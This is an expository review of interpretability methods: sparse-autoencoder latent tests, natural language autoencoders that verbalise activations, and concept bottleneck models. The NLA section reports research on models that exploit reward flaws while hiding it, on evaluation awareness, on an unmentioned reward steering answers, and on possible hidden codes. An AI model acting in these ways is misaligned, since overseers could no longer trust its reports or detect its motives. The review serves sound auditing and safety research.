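Paulo and Belrose's intruder tests remove the explanation from the comparison by showing the judge examples instead. The judge sees five short passages. Four activate the latent to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The tests mark the activating tokens in the four passages and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. The judge has to pick out the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

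The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 latents from SAEs for four layers of SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They were right 64% of the time, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest tenth of the activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on only one in seven. Most latents therefore follow some pattern that a person can recognise from four examples. However, the researchers were the only human judges, and they had more experience with such latents than most people.

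Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores for individual latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. The people usually did better than Claude. This makes it less likely that language models succeed by finding convoluted patterns that people would miss. If they did, the test would be useless as a measure of human understanding.

An earlier version of the study, on 56 latents, compared more judges and scores. Llama 3.1 8B, which served as the simulator for Gemma, agreed least with the human judges and identified only 27% of the intruders, hardly better than guessing. It could barely identify the patterns even when shown examples, so its failure to predict latents from a one-sentence description is weak evidence about the latents. The human intruder scores had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. Some latents evidently have a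 pattern that people recognise but that the explanation doesn't convey to a model, or that the model fails to apply.

However, the intruder test is much easier than simulation. A person who notices that all four examples contain the word "stop" will reject a passage about steel prices without having to decide whether the latent also activates on "bus stop". Even with a score of 80% on such tests, simulating a dictionary of 32,768 latents could produce far too many false positives.

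In a variant of the test based on activation strength, all five passages activated the latent, but the intruder came from a different tenth of the latent's activation range. Llama 3.1 70B identified a very weak activation among very strong ones 51% of the time. It did no better than chance when the other four passages were weak, and identified a strong activation among weak ones only about 13% of the time. If the latents represented simple matters of degree, such as how angry a passage is, the test should have been about equally easy in both directions. This fits the low correlations for values on Gemma. The strength of an activation often doesn't seem to correspond to anything visible in the text, so a more detailed explanation might not help the simulator predict it.

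### Latents that stay inactive on text like their own examples

A latent can have a clear pattern but not follow it reliably. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests this without a written explanation of the latent. GPT-4.1 mini reads 15 passages that activate the latent and writes ten new ones with the same properties. Feature sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate the latent. It is a property of the latent, unlike a simulator's sensitivity, which measures how many active latents the simulator finds.

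The paper applied the test to a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million latents. Among 1,347 latents with excellent interpretability scores, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. GPT-4.1 mini might have caused these failures, so people compared some of the failed passages with real examples without knowing which was which. They called 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's known examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the latent.

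In a substitution test, a reasonable prediction can be a false positive because the latent is unreliable. Suppose a latent's examples all mention watermelons, but the latent is active on only half of the passages about them. A simulator that predicts activity on every passage about watermelons will be wrong half the time. Average feature sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Even with ideal explanations, a simulator's expected precision on the million-latent SAEs would therefore be no more than about 86%. That would seriously limit a good simulator, but it explains very little of the gap when precision is below 1%.

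These averages probably make the dictionaries look better than they are, because the method leaves out rare latents and those that need a long context. It excluded 79% of the latents in the SAEs with a million latents.

Absorption is one known cause of unreliable latents. When a dictionary contains both a general latent for mathematics and a specific one for algebra, training for sparsity can leave the general latent inactive on algebra. The natural explanation of the general latent, "mathematics", then has an exception that can be understood only by looking at the rest of the dictionary.

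The TopK rule creates a similar dependence for every latent. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked which latents in GPT-2 stayed active. Latents that had been just above the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, because a small change in wording let other latents overtake them. Those far above the cutoff dropped out less than 1% of the time. Among latents active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, the share that stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128, although the reconstruction improved. Adding a training objective that keeps active latents ahead of their closest competitors raised this share by 8.83 percentage points.

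The two papers disagree about what makes latents unreliable. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* found that wider dictionaries had less reliable latents in all seven kinds of SAE it compared, and that having more latents active per token generally helped. In the GPT-2 study, width made almost no difference, and having more latents active made them less reliable. The TopK rule alone doesn't explain the disagreement over width, because TopK was one of the seven kinds. The two papers also used different models, different ways of writing new passages and different ranges of latents, and any of these might be responsible. For the substitution test, these trends matter less than how TopK selects latents. If a latent is active only when it outranks others, a description of that latent alone isn't enough to predict exactly when it is active. The Pythia transcoder uses the same rule,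 and its average latent is active on only 0.1% of tokens, even less often than the rare latents in the GPT-2 study.

### Latents with no rule that people can state

Some latents are reliable but respond to something that a reader of the text can't easily see. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. When they removed these latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, it had almost no latents this active, so the latents reflect something in the model rather than an accident of training.

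Several of these latents have a clear function. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, a rule a person could state and apply by counting. Others, in the last layers, make the next word more likely to begin with a particular letter. One that promotes words starting with R is active on 16% of tokens. A simulator would have to guess what the model is about to predict, as it would for the latent that promotes feminine pronouns. A third group is associated with how uncertain the model is about the next token, which nobody can determine from the text.

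Some latents seem to change their meaning from one document to another. In layer 12, two latents with opposite directions separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues strengthened one of them, a judge could usually link the model's output to what that latent had tracked in the same text. When the judge was given examples from other texts instead, it found the link unclear about 70% of the time. The latents may mark which of two topics is current. If so, no list of topics would explain them, and a simulator would first have to work out which latent the network had assigned to which topic.

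Sun and colleagues could explain less than half of these dense latents. A dictionary contains few of them, but they make up a disproportionate share of the latents active on each token. Ten latents that are each active on 30% of tokens contribute an average of three active latents per token, as many as about 3,000 typical latents in the Pythia transcoder.

### Telling the causes apart

Simulated features can fail for three reasons, each with different implications for whether people understand the network. If the explanations are too vague, people may already recognise the latents and only need to describe them in more detail. If the simulator is too weak, the failure is little evidence about the quality of the explanations, and a better simulator could pass the test with the same ones. If the latents follow no rule that people can state, more detailed descriptions won't help, and researchers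 need a different dictionary or a different kind of explanation.

The existing results come from different models, latents and simulators, so they can't show how much each cause contributes. A single experiment could measure this by separately varying the simulator and the information it receives. For the same latents and tokens, each simulator would receive the usual one-sentence explanation, a long explanation that its author had revised against similar latents, or a set of labelled examples with no explanation. The simulators would range from an 8B model to the strongest current one, and people would judge a smaller sample.

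| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Stronger readers do much better with the same short explanation | The simulator was too weak |
| The same reader does much better with a long explanation or with examples | The short explanation was too vague |
| Examples help a great deal, but even careful long explanations do not | People can recognise the pattern but not put it into words |
| Every reader does badly, even with many examples | The latent follows no rule that readers can find in the text |

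The examples would need to include hard negatives, such as "bus stop" for a latent that needs "don't stop". The experiment would also need a control with artificial latents whose rule the researchers had chosen, such as "active on 'stop' directly after 'don't' or 'can't'". A simulator that often misapplies this exact rule is too weak, however it performs on real latents. Sampling would reduce the computation needed. Simulating all the active latents and 1,000 random inactive ones per token, as in the Gemma study, would provide a million inactive cases from 1,000 tokens, enough to distinguish a specificity of 99.9% from 99.99%.

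When every reader fails, the researchers could train a separate model on many thousands of labelled passages to predict the latent from the text. If that model fails too, the latent may depend more on details of the dictionary, such as the TopK cutoff, than on any property of the text. If it succeeds, the text does determine when the latent is active, but the rule for this would exist only in the weights of another unexplained network.

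## Natural language autoencoders: turning an activation into text and back

Simulated latents fail largely because the simulator has to rule out tens of thousands of inactive latents on every token. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid this problem by not using a dictionary of latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Anthropic, May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one language model to describe a whole activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

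### How the two models learn

The verbaliser is a copy of the target model, the one whose activations people want to read. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector. The experimenters insert the activation at one position in the prompt, where the vector for a word would normally go. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages, at most about 500 tokens in total.

The reconstructor is a copy of the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from. Its only input is the description. A learned linear map turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the reconstructed vector.

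Write h for the original activation, d for the description and R(d) for the reconstruction. Training minimises

E‖h − R(d)‖²

where E is the average over activations from a large body of text and over the descriptions that the verbaliser writes for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with each description as the input and the original activation as the target. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is a sequence of separate words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training raises the probability of those that gave the smallest reconstruction error.

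Training is unstable if both models start as copies of the target. The verbaliser has never received an activation from the middle of the network in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that stopped at a random point and listed the features it guessed a language model would use to predict what came next. It saw only the text, not the activations. The verbaliser then learned to produce these lists from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list.

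During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's wording close to what it was after this supervised start. The objective itself doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs without the supervised start, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − R(d)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. After the initial supervised training, the FVE was usually 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 GPUs and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

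To see how close such a reconstruction is, suppose the average of the unit-length activations has a length of 0.7. The average squared distance from it is then 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and an FVE of 0.7 leaves an average squared error of 30% of that, or 0.153. Two unit vectors separated by an angle θ have a squared distance of 2(1 − cos θ), so a reconstruction of length 1 would be about 23 degrees from the original. Always guessing the average direction would be about 46 degrees off.

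### What the score leaves out

The substitution test uses a single explanation of a latent, written in advance, to predict the latent's value on all new text. An NLA instead receives each activation and writes a new description of it. For the activation at "stop" in "please don't stop singing", it might describe a plea to continue, and for the one in "she waited at the bus stop", a scene about public transport. Both descriptions could be accurate, but neither gives the reader a rule for predicting what the network will compute at the next "stop".

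This makes the NLA's task easier. The description doesn't have to list what is absent, and the reconstructor trains on the verbaliser's output, so it can learn the verbaliser's writing patterns. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, Llama had no such training and had never seen the activations it was predicting.

An NLA could also score well by quoting the input text, because the reconstructor consists of the target model's own layers and can partly recompute an activation from the text that produced it. NLA descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences, but they are too short to reproduce the long contexts used in training.

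Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how well activations of Qwen3-8B, an open model, could be reconstructed from quoted text alone. They trained a reconstructor that received the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, within the range Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported for NLAs. The models differ, so this doesn't mean that the NLA descriptions add nothing. But an FVE of 0.6 or 0.7 is weak evidence that a description reveals more than the last few words of the text do. Papers on NLAs should report this baseline next to their scores, just as a substitution test needs a run without explanations.

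FVE also compares vectors, whereas the substitution test compares behaviour. The 20% to 40% of the variance that NLAs leave unexplained may not matter, or it may include exactly what the later layers need. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report the rise in loss or the KL divergence from running a language model on NLA reconstructions, and no other published experiment appears to have done so.

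Such an experiment would replace each activation h at one layer with

‖h‖ · R(d) / ‖R(d)‖

The factor ‖h‖ restores the original length, which the description doesn't have to convey because training ignores it. The control runs could use the average activation, a reconstruction from another token's description, and a reconstruction from the last 12 tokens of the text. Describing 10,000 activations takes about five million tokens of text, which is manageable and far less work than Paulo and Belrose's simulation of the same number of tokens.

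A low loss would show that the descriptions contain most of what the network uses at that layer. It would still be weaker evidence of understanding than a good result with simulated latents, because the verbaliser takes as input the activations that the description is supposed to replace.

### Editing a description and running the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions are connected to the model's behaviour. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

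The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions and used the difference, Δ = R(d_edited) − R(d), to steer the model. At the line break, the original activation h became

h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. At strengths of 0.5 or more, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

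Steering keeps the original activation, including everything the NLA failed to describe. If α makes the added vector equal to Δ, the new activation is R(d_edited) + (h − R(d)), the edited reconstruction plus the original reconstruction error. A substitution test in which the experimenter adds the SAE's error back has the same form. Steering can therefore work even when the reconstruction is poor, as long as the edit moves the reconstruction in the right direction.

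The researchers also tried direct patching, which replaces the original activation with the edited reconstruction, scaled to the same length. This did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6. On the older Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when they used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the model's planning.

Direct patching is a substitution test at a single token. The Haiku result shows that a description can carry enough of an activation to control a particular choice, but not how much else the replacement disturbed. The failure on Opus is harder to interpret because the reconstruction may have lost the plan, or the plan may depend on another layer or on several tokens. In the second case, even a perfect reconstruction at the line break would have failed. Researchers could check this by inserting a real activation from a couplet that the model ends with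 "mouse". If the rhyme still didn't change, the reconstructor would not be the cause of the failure.

In another experiment, the researchers used a system prompt to promise Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. The model nearly always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered with the difference, which made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. This is better evidence than the rhyme experiment that the description captured something the model used in choosing its answer, because the edit did not supply the new answer, whereas the rhyme edit put the word "mouse" into the description. But the behaviour changed with the size of the promised reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

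### True and false claims

Because the verbaliser and reconstructor train together, they could develop a hidden code, such as using an unusual word order to stand for a direction in activation space. A description could then have a high FVE even if its apparent meaning was irrelevant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French or shuffling their bullet points lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening them to two or three sentences lowered the FVE considerably, but shortening also removes ordinary information.

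These tests make a code based on exact wording unlikely, but they don't rule out one based on content. If the verbaliser names the same wrong Korean king whenever a passage concerns Korean history, the reconstructor can learn what that name indicates, and the false claim survives both paraphrase and translation.

NLA descriptions often contain false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA's description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check many claims against the text and found that 64% of claims about general themes were true, compared with 28% about named people or things and 24% about details. The overall share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for recurring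 themes and give less weight to claims that appear only once.

They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. The reconstructor therefore relies somewhat more on true claims, but the results were too noisy to tell whether any single claim is true.

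Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found better evidence that the verbaliser responds to what a vector contains. They tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". For this example, they added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and had the verbaliser describe the result. The descriptions named the expected word, here "queen", 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The figure was still 77% to 82% for analogies in which the activation for the third word (here "woman") never produced the expected word by itself. No text had produced the combined vectors, so the verbaliser could not have succeeded by reconstructing a source passage. But single words are much simpler than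 a model's reasoning in the middle of a long task.

In summer 2026, researchers trained NLAs on the small model Qwen2.5-7B to see how much the descriptions depend on Claude's initial guesses. In one run, they added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every guess. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within the first eighth of the run, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstruction.

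In another run they had Claude write guesses that were related to the text but false. They compared the resulting NLA with one trained in the usual way by having Claude Opus 4.8 judge claims about 1,000 new passages.

| Initial guesses | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Correct claims before | Correct claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

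In the NLA that started from ordinary guesses, correct claims became rarer as the reconstruction improved. The NLA that started from false guesses ended with nearly the same FVE but fewer than a tenth as many correct claims. Both kept some true information, since even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. That word may account for most of the FVE. An NLA that learned to write only the closing paragraph, about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

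These figures come from a small model and a small training set, and larger NLAs evidently do better. The Opus 4.6 NLA made true claims far more often, although its FVE was only 0.61. A higher FVE therefore does not mean more truthful descriptions.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

An NLA's statements about the text are easy to check, but people most want its statements about what an activation does inside the model, which are much harder to check. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score doesn't test these statements at all.

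In one hypothetical example, a description says that an activation occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the reconstructor may need nothing else. In that case, deleting the second part would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector. The reconstruction score therefore can't distinguish the two claims, but an experimenter could do so by suppressing the activation and checking whether the model becomes blunter.

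They interpret the deletion experiment less favourably than the researchers who ran it. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's reasoning. If related false claims help more than unrelated ones, the reconstruction apparently improves when a claim is closer to the right topic. True claims would then help most simply because they are usually closest.

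Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that their example is extreme, that words about an activation's role may affect the reconstruction, and that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a good reconstruction as proof. The NLA paper supports each case study with evidence from another method. For instance, when early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language.

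The steering experiments offer the best reply to Šekrst and Geld. Changing "reward" to "penalty" altered the reconstruction enough to change the model's answers, so words about an activation's role can matter. Šekrst and Geld answer that the new word merely selected a different region of activation space, and that steering, not the reconstruction score, revealed what that region does. They are right about the score, but the experiments show that an NLA can supply both a hypothesis and an easy way to test it, which is considerably better than a description alone.

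The Carthage experiment weakens one part of their argument. Because descriptions have a limited length, training tends to remove words that don't help the reconstruction, so a claim about the model's reasoning that remains probably does help. However, the run with false guesses shows that a claim can help without being true.

The disagreement matters most for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, reports a rate of 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% on ordinary conversations. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it about the same. Steering the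 model towards or away from awareness moved the rate in the expected direction.

Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the model differs between tests and ordinary use. But a state that merely represented a benchmark's format, or a prompt's artificial tone, could pass all of these checks. Researchers can't look up what the model believes, so they can't check the description against it. The announcement introduces NLAs as a method that "does speak for itself", which suggests more certainty than these checks provide, although it also warns that descriptions can be wrong.

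The two philosophers suggest printing claims that identify an activation separately from claims about its role, and marking the claims about its role as hypotheses until an intervention supports them. To test one of these hypotheses, a researcher could edit it in the text and run the reconstructor again. If the reconstructed vector doesn't change, the score gives the claim no support. If the vector changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two vectors and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

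### Better reconstruction and worse auditing

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA descriptions become more useful to people as reconstruction improves. They trained 12 NLAs on Qwen3-8B, three with each of four versions of the method, and scored them on several tasks over 500 steps of reinforcement learning. All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 steps, but two then fell while the reconstructions kept improving.

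One of the two tasks used mathematics problems that Qwen had to answer without writing out any reasoning. A judge checked whether the NLA's description of the activation just before the answer mentioned a plausible way to solve the problem. The other task used prose written between 1700 and 1920, and the judge had to infer the period from the descriptions of a few activations.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the description may leave out information useful to an auditor in favor of information that helps the reconstructor more. For example, a description of how Qwen solved a problem might account for little of the activation's variance, and less than a quotation from the problem would. If so, longer training with the same objective would not fix these omissions.

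Other scores followed different patterns. The NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words that Qwen had been trained to conceal, but after about 100 steps they stopped getting better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. This may be because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing cite a finding that NLAs and similar tools don't help predict how editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour.

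Qwen was usually better at judging a text's period, or its author's age or native language, from a few NLA descriptions than from the text itself. The descriptions therefore revealed information that Qwen did not report reliably when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did better from the text alone, so the advantage may disappear for more capable models.

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accuracy in a final 50 steps of training. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the descriptions by checking them against the text and several continuations that Qwen might write. The claims became substantially more accurate, but the NLAs became worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had added to Qwen's activations. When they used an accuracy reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Bazzani and Mossing instructed Claude to give no credit or penalty for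 claims about Qwen's inner state, since it had no way to check them. The reward can therefore make descriptions of the text more accurate, but it does not address the problem that Šekrst and Geld describe.

NLAs can still help investigators without solving that problem. Anthropic gave automated auditors a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Auditors with an NLA, but without the training data, identified this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without an NLA did so in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

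The NLA in this test also started as a copy of the altered Haiku, whose training had included documents about these flaws. It may have drawn on what it learned from those documents as well as on the activations. This matters little to an auditor looking for leads, but it weakens the evidence that the descriptions report what the activations contain.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since put more of its effort into investigations of this kind. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 18 months, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour in Claude models.

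Lindsey also gives a practical reason for the change, which is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output may miss more of its problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. In its May announcement, Anthropic said it used NLAs to audit models before release but tried to confirm the NLAs' output by other methods before fully trusting it.

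## Models trained to run on human concepts

Simulated latents and NLAs both rely on descriptions of a network that has already learned its features. The designers of a concept bottleneck model first choose a list of human concepts, then train the network to predict their values from the input and let it use only those values to reach an answer.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built models of this kind for two tasks. The first was grading the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists had annotated, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was identifying the species of a photographed bird from 200 options, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

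Write x for the image, c for the concept values that human annotators gave it, and y for the correct answer. The model consists of two networks, one after the other:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The bottleneck is the layer ĉ, which has one unit per concept and is the only route from the image to the answer.

Koh and colleagues trained the two networks in three ways. In independent training, g learns to predict the annotators' concept values and f learns to predict the answer from those same human values, so f receives g's predictions only once the model is in use. In sequential training, g learns in the same way, but f learns from g's predictions, including their mistakes. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to minimise

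L(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where L measures the error of a prediction and λ sets how much the concepts matter compared with the answer. If λ is zero, this is an ordinary network, and its middle units need not have anything to do with the concepts.

| Model | Error in X-ray grade (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
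| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays the bottleneck cost nothing. On the birds it cost between two and seven percentage points, and the joint model lost least.

### Correcting a concept by hand

A person who notices that the model has a concept wrong can replace its value and have f recompute the answer:

ŷ = f(ĉ₁, …, cⱼ, …, ĉₖ)

Koh and colleagues call this test-time intervention. It is a substitution by people, because an expert's value for "bone spur" or "wing colour" enters the running network in place of the network's own. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that f computes the arthritis grade as

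0.2 + 0.5 × (bone spurs) + 0.6 × (joint narrowing)

For one X-ray, g predicts 2 for bone spurs and 1 for narrowing, which gives a grade of 1.8. A radiologist sees that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image and changes the bone spur value to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.8. If the correct grade is 1, the error falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

An expert can improve the network's answer by correcting a value it got wrong, whereas a simulated latent can at best match the network's own value.

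In the experiments, annotations from the datasets stood in for a live expert. Replacing two of the ten X-ray concepts lowered the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports an error of 0.16 when f received all ten true values and 0.44 when it received the independent model's predictions. Most of the error evidently came from reading the X-rays, not from combining the findings into a grade.

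Live experts would probably improve the predictions less than the recorded values did. Radiologists had assessed most of the ten concepts only in people who at some point had clear arthritis in at least one knee, and the researchers filled in zeros for everyone else, so the "expert" values partly reveal the grade. In the bird data, each photograph is labeled with the attributes that annotators most often gave its species, so a corrected attribute describes the species even if the particular bird looks different.

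Interventions worked best on the independent models, whose second network was trained on concept values supplied by humans. They did not help the joint model on the birds. When a joint model for X-rays was trained with very little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01), substituting correct values made its grades slightly worse.

### When a concept's value carries other information

Margeloiu and colleagues trained X-ray models with only one concept each. A single finding should not be enough to grade the arthritis in a knee well. For one of the ten concepts, a predictor given the true value had an error of 0.80, and the independent model, which had to predict the value first, had an error of 0.79. The joint model's error was 0.44, almost as low as its 0.42 with all ten concepts. Its concept unit must have carried information about the severity of the arthritis as well as the finding it was named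 after.

Researchers call this leakage. It is possible because a unit's value is usually a number with many decimal places, while the concept itself has only two or a few levels. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the concepts are useless for the task. But g can give fur a slightly higher probability than tail for cats and do the opposite for dogs, and f can learn to compare the two. With invented numbers, let f compute

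P(cat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−100 × (fur − tail)))

| Photograph and source of the values | Fur | Tail | P(cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, model's own values | 0.98 | 0.96 | 88% |
| Dog, model's own values | 0.96 | 0.98 | 12% |
| Dog, after a person confirms the fur | 1 | 0.98 | 88% |
| Dog, after a person confirms both | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The model classifies both animals correctly, and its concept predictions look very accurate. But when a person correctly confirms that the dog has fur, the model misclassifies it as a cat. Also confirming the tail removes the rest of the hidden signal, and the model's classification is then no better than chance.

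*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* makes this measurable. The 2024 paper defines leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, given the true concepts in the first term and both the true concepts and the model's values in the second. If half the photographs show cats and the model's values always follow the pattern in the table, the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty and the model's values remove it, so the leakage is one bit.

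Training the concept predictor g first, without reference to the task, doesn't prevent leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to decide whether a digit was odd or even from two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", but the data contained no fours or fives. The true value of both concepts was always "no", which allowed no better than 50% accuracy. The model reached 69% because g's probabilities depended on how closely an image resembled a four or a five, and this differed between the other digits.

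Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues used an artificial task in which the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, and trained a model with units for only two of them. Predicting from the true values of those two concepts would give an AUC of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model achieved 0.999 because both units had come to carry information about the missing concept.

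Havasi and colleagues measured how much damage this does on the bird photographs. Soft models pass probabilities to f, while hard models pass only yes-or-no values. The second column gives the share of photographs for which a model predicted all 112 attributes correctly.

| Model | All attributes right | Species right | Effect of correct human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | Accuracy rises |
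| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | Accuracy falls |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | Accuracy falls |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | Accuracy rises |
| Hard, attributes predicted one after another | 81.4% | 81.7% | Accuracy rises |

The model in the third row almost never got every attribute right, but it identified the species correctly more than four times in five. Koh and colleagues had used the same λ for their joint bird model, and its average error per attribute, 3.1%, looked slightly better than the independent model's 3.4%. The average error can be the same whether a model makes many mistakes on half of the photographs or a few on nearly all of them.

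Replacing all of a model's concept values with correct human ones in effect tests the concept names by substitution. The soft joint models fail this test, although their accuracy in normal use does not reveal the problem.

### Remedies and what they cost

Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only method that keeps the concepts meaningful. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, independently trained models misidentified 24.0% of birds, compared with 19.9% for jointly trained models. The choice of method made little difference on the X-rays.

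Passing only yes-or-no values prevents the main form of leakage, since a cat and a dog both become "fur: yes, tail: yes". On the birds, the hard model was about three percentage points less accurate than the best soft one. This is partly because the basic design predicts each concept separately. If the model gives fur and scales a probability of 50% each, drawing the two values separately will, a quarter of the time, produce an animal with both. Havasi and colleagues therefore had the model predict the concepts one after another, taking the earlier ones into account. This reduced the loss of accuracy to one point, but training took about five times as long in total as for a soft model on the birds, and seven times as long on a set of hospital records.

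Hard values can leak information too. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random boundaries in the data, could carry a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits. Making the concepts uncorrelated didn't stop leakage, because uncorrelated values can still depend on one another. A newer design represents each concept with a vector, which can make the model more accurate. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that this tends to increase leakage, because a vector can hold more unintended information than a single number.

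If the named concepts don't contain enough information for the task, designers can add a side channel, a second route from the input to the answer whose units have no human names. Koh and colleagues were wary of side channels because if a person corrects "bone spur" but the side channel also encodes the spur, the correction changes only part of what f uses. In Mahinpei and colleagues' artificial task, an extra unit that could learn the missing concept did not reliably do so, and the named units remained contaminated.

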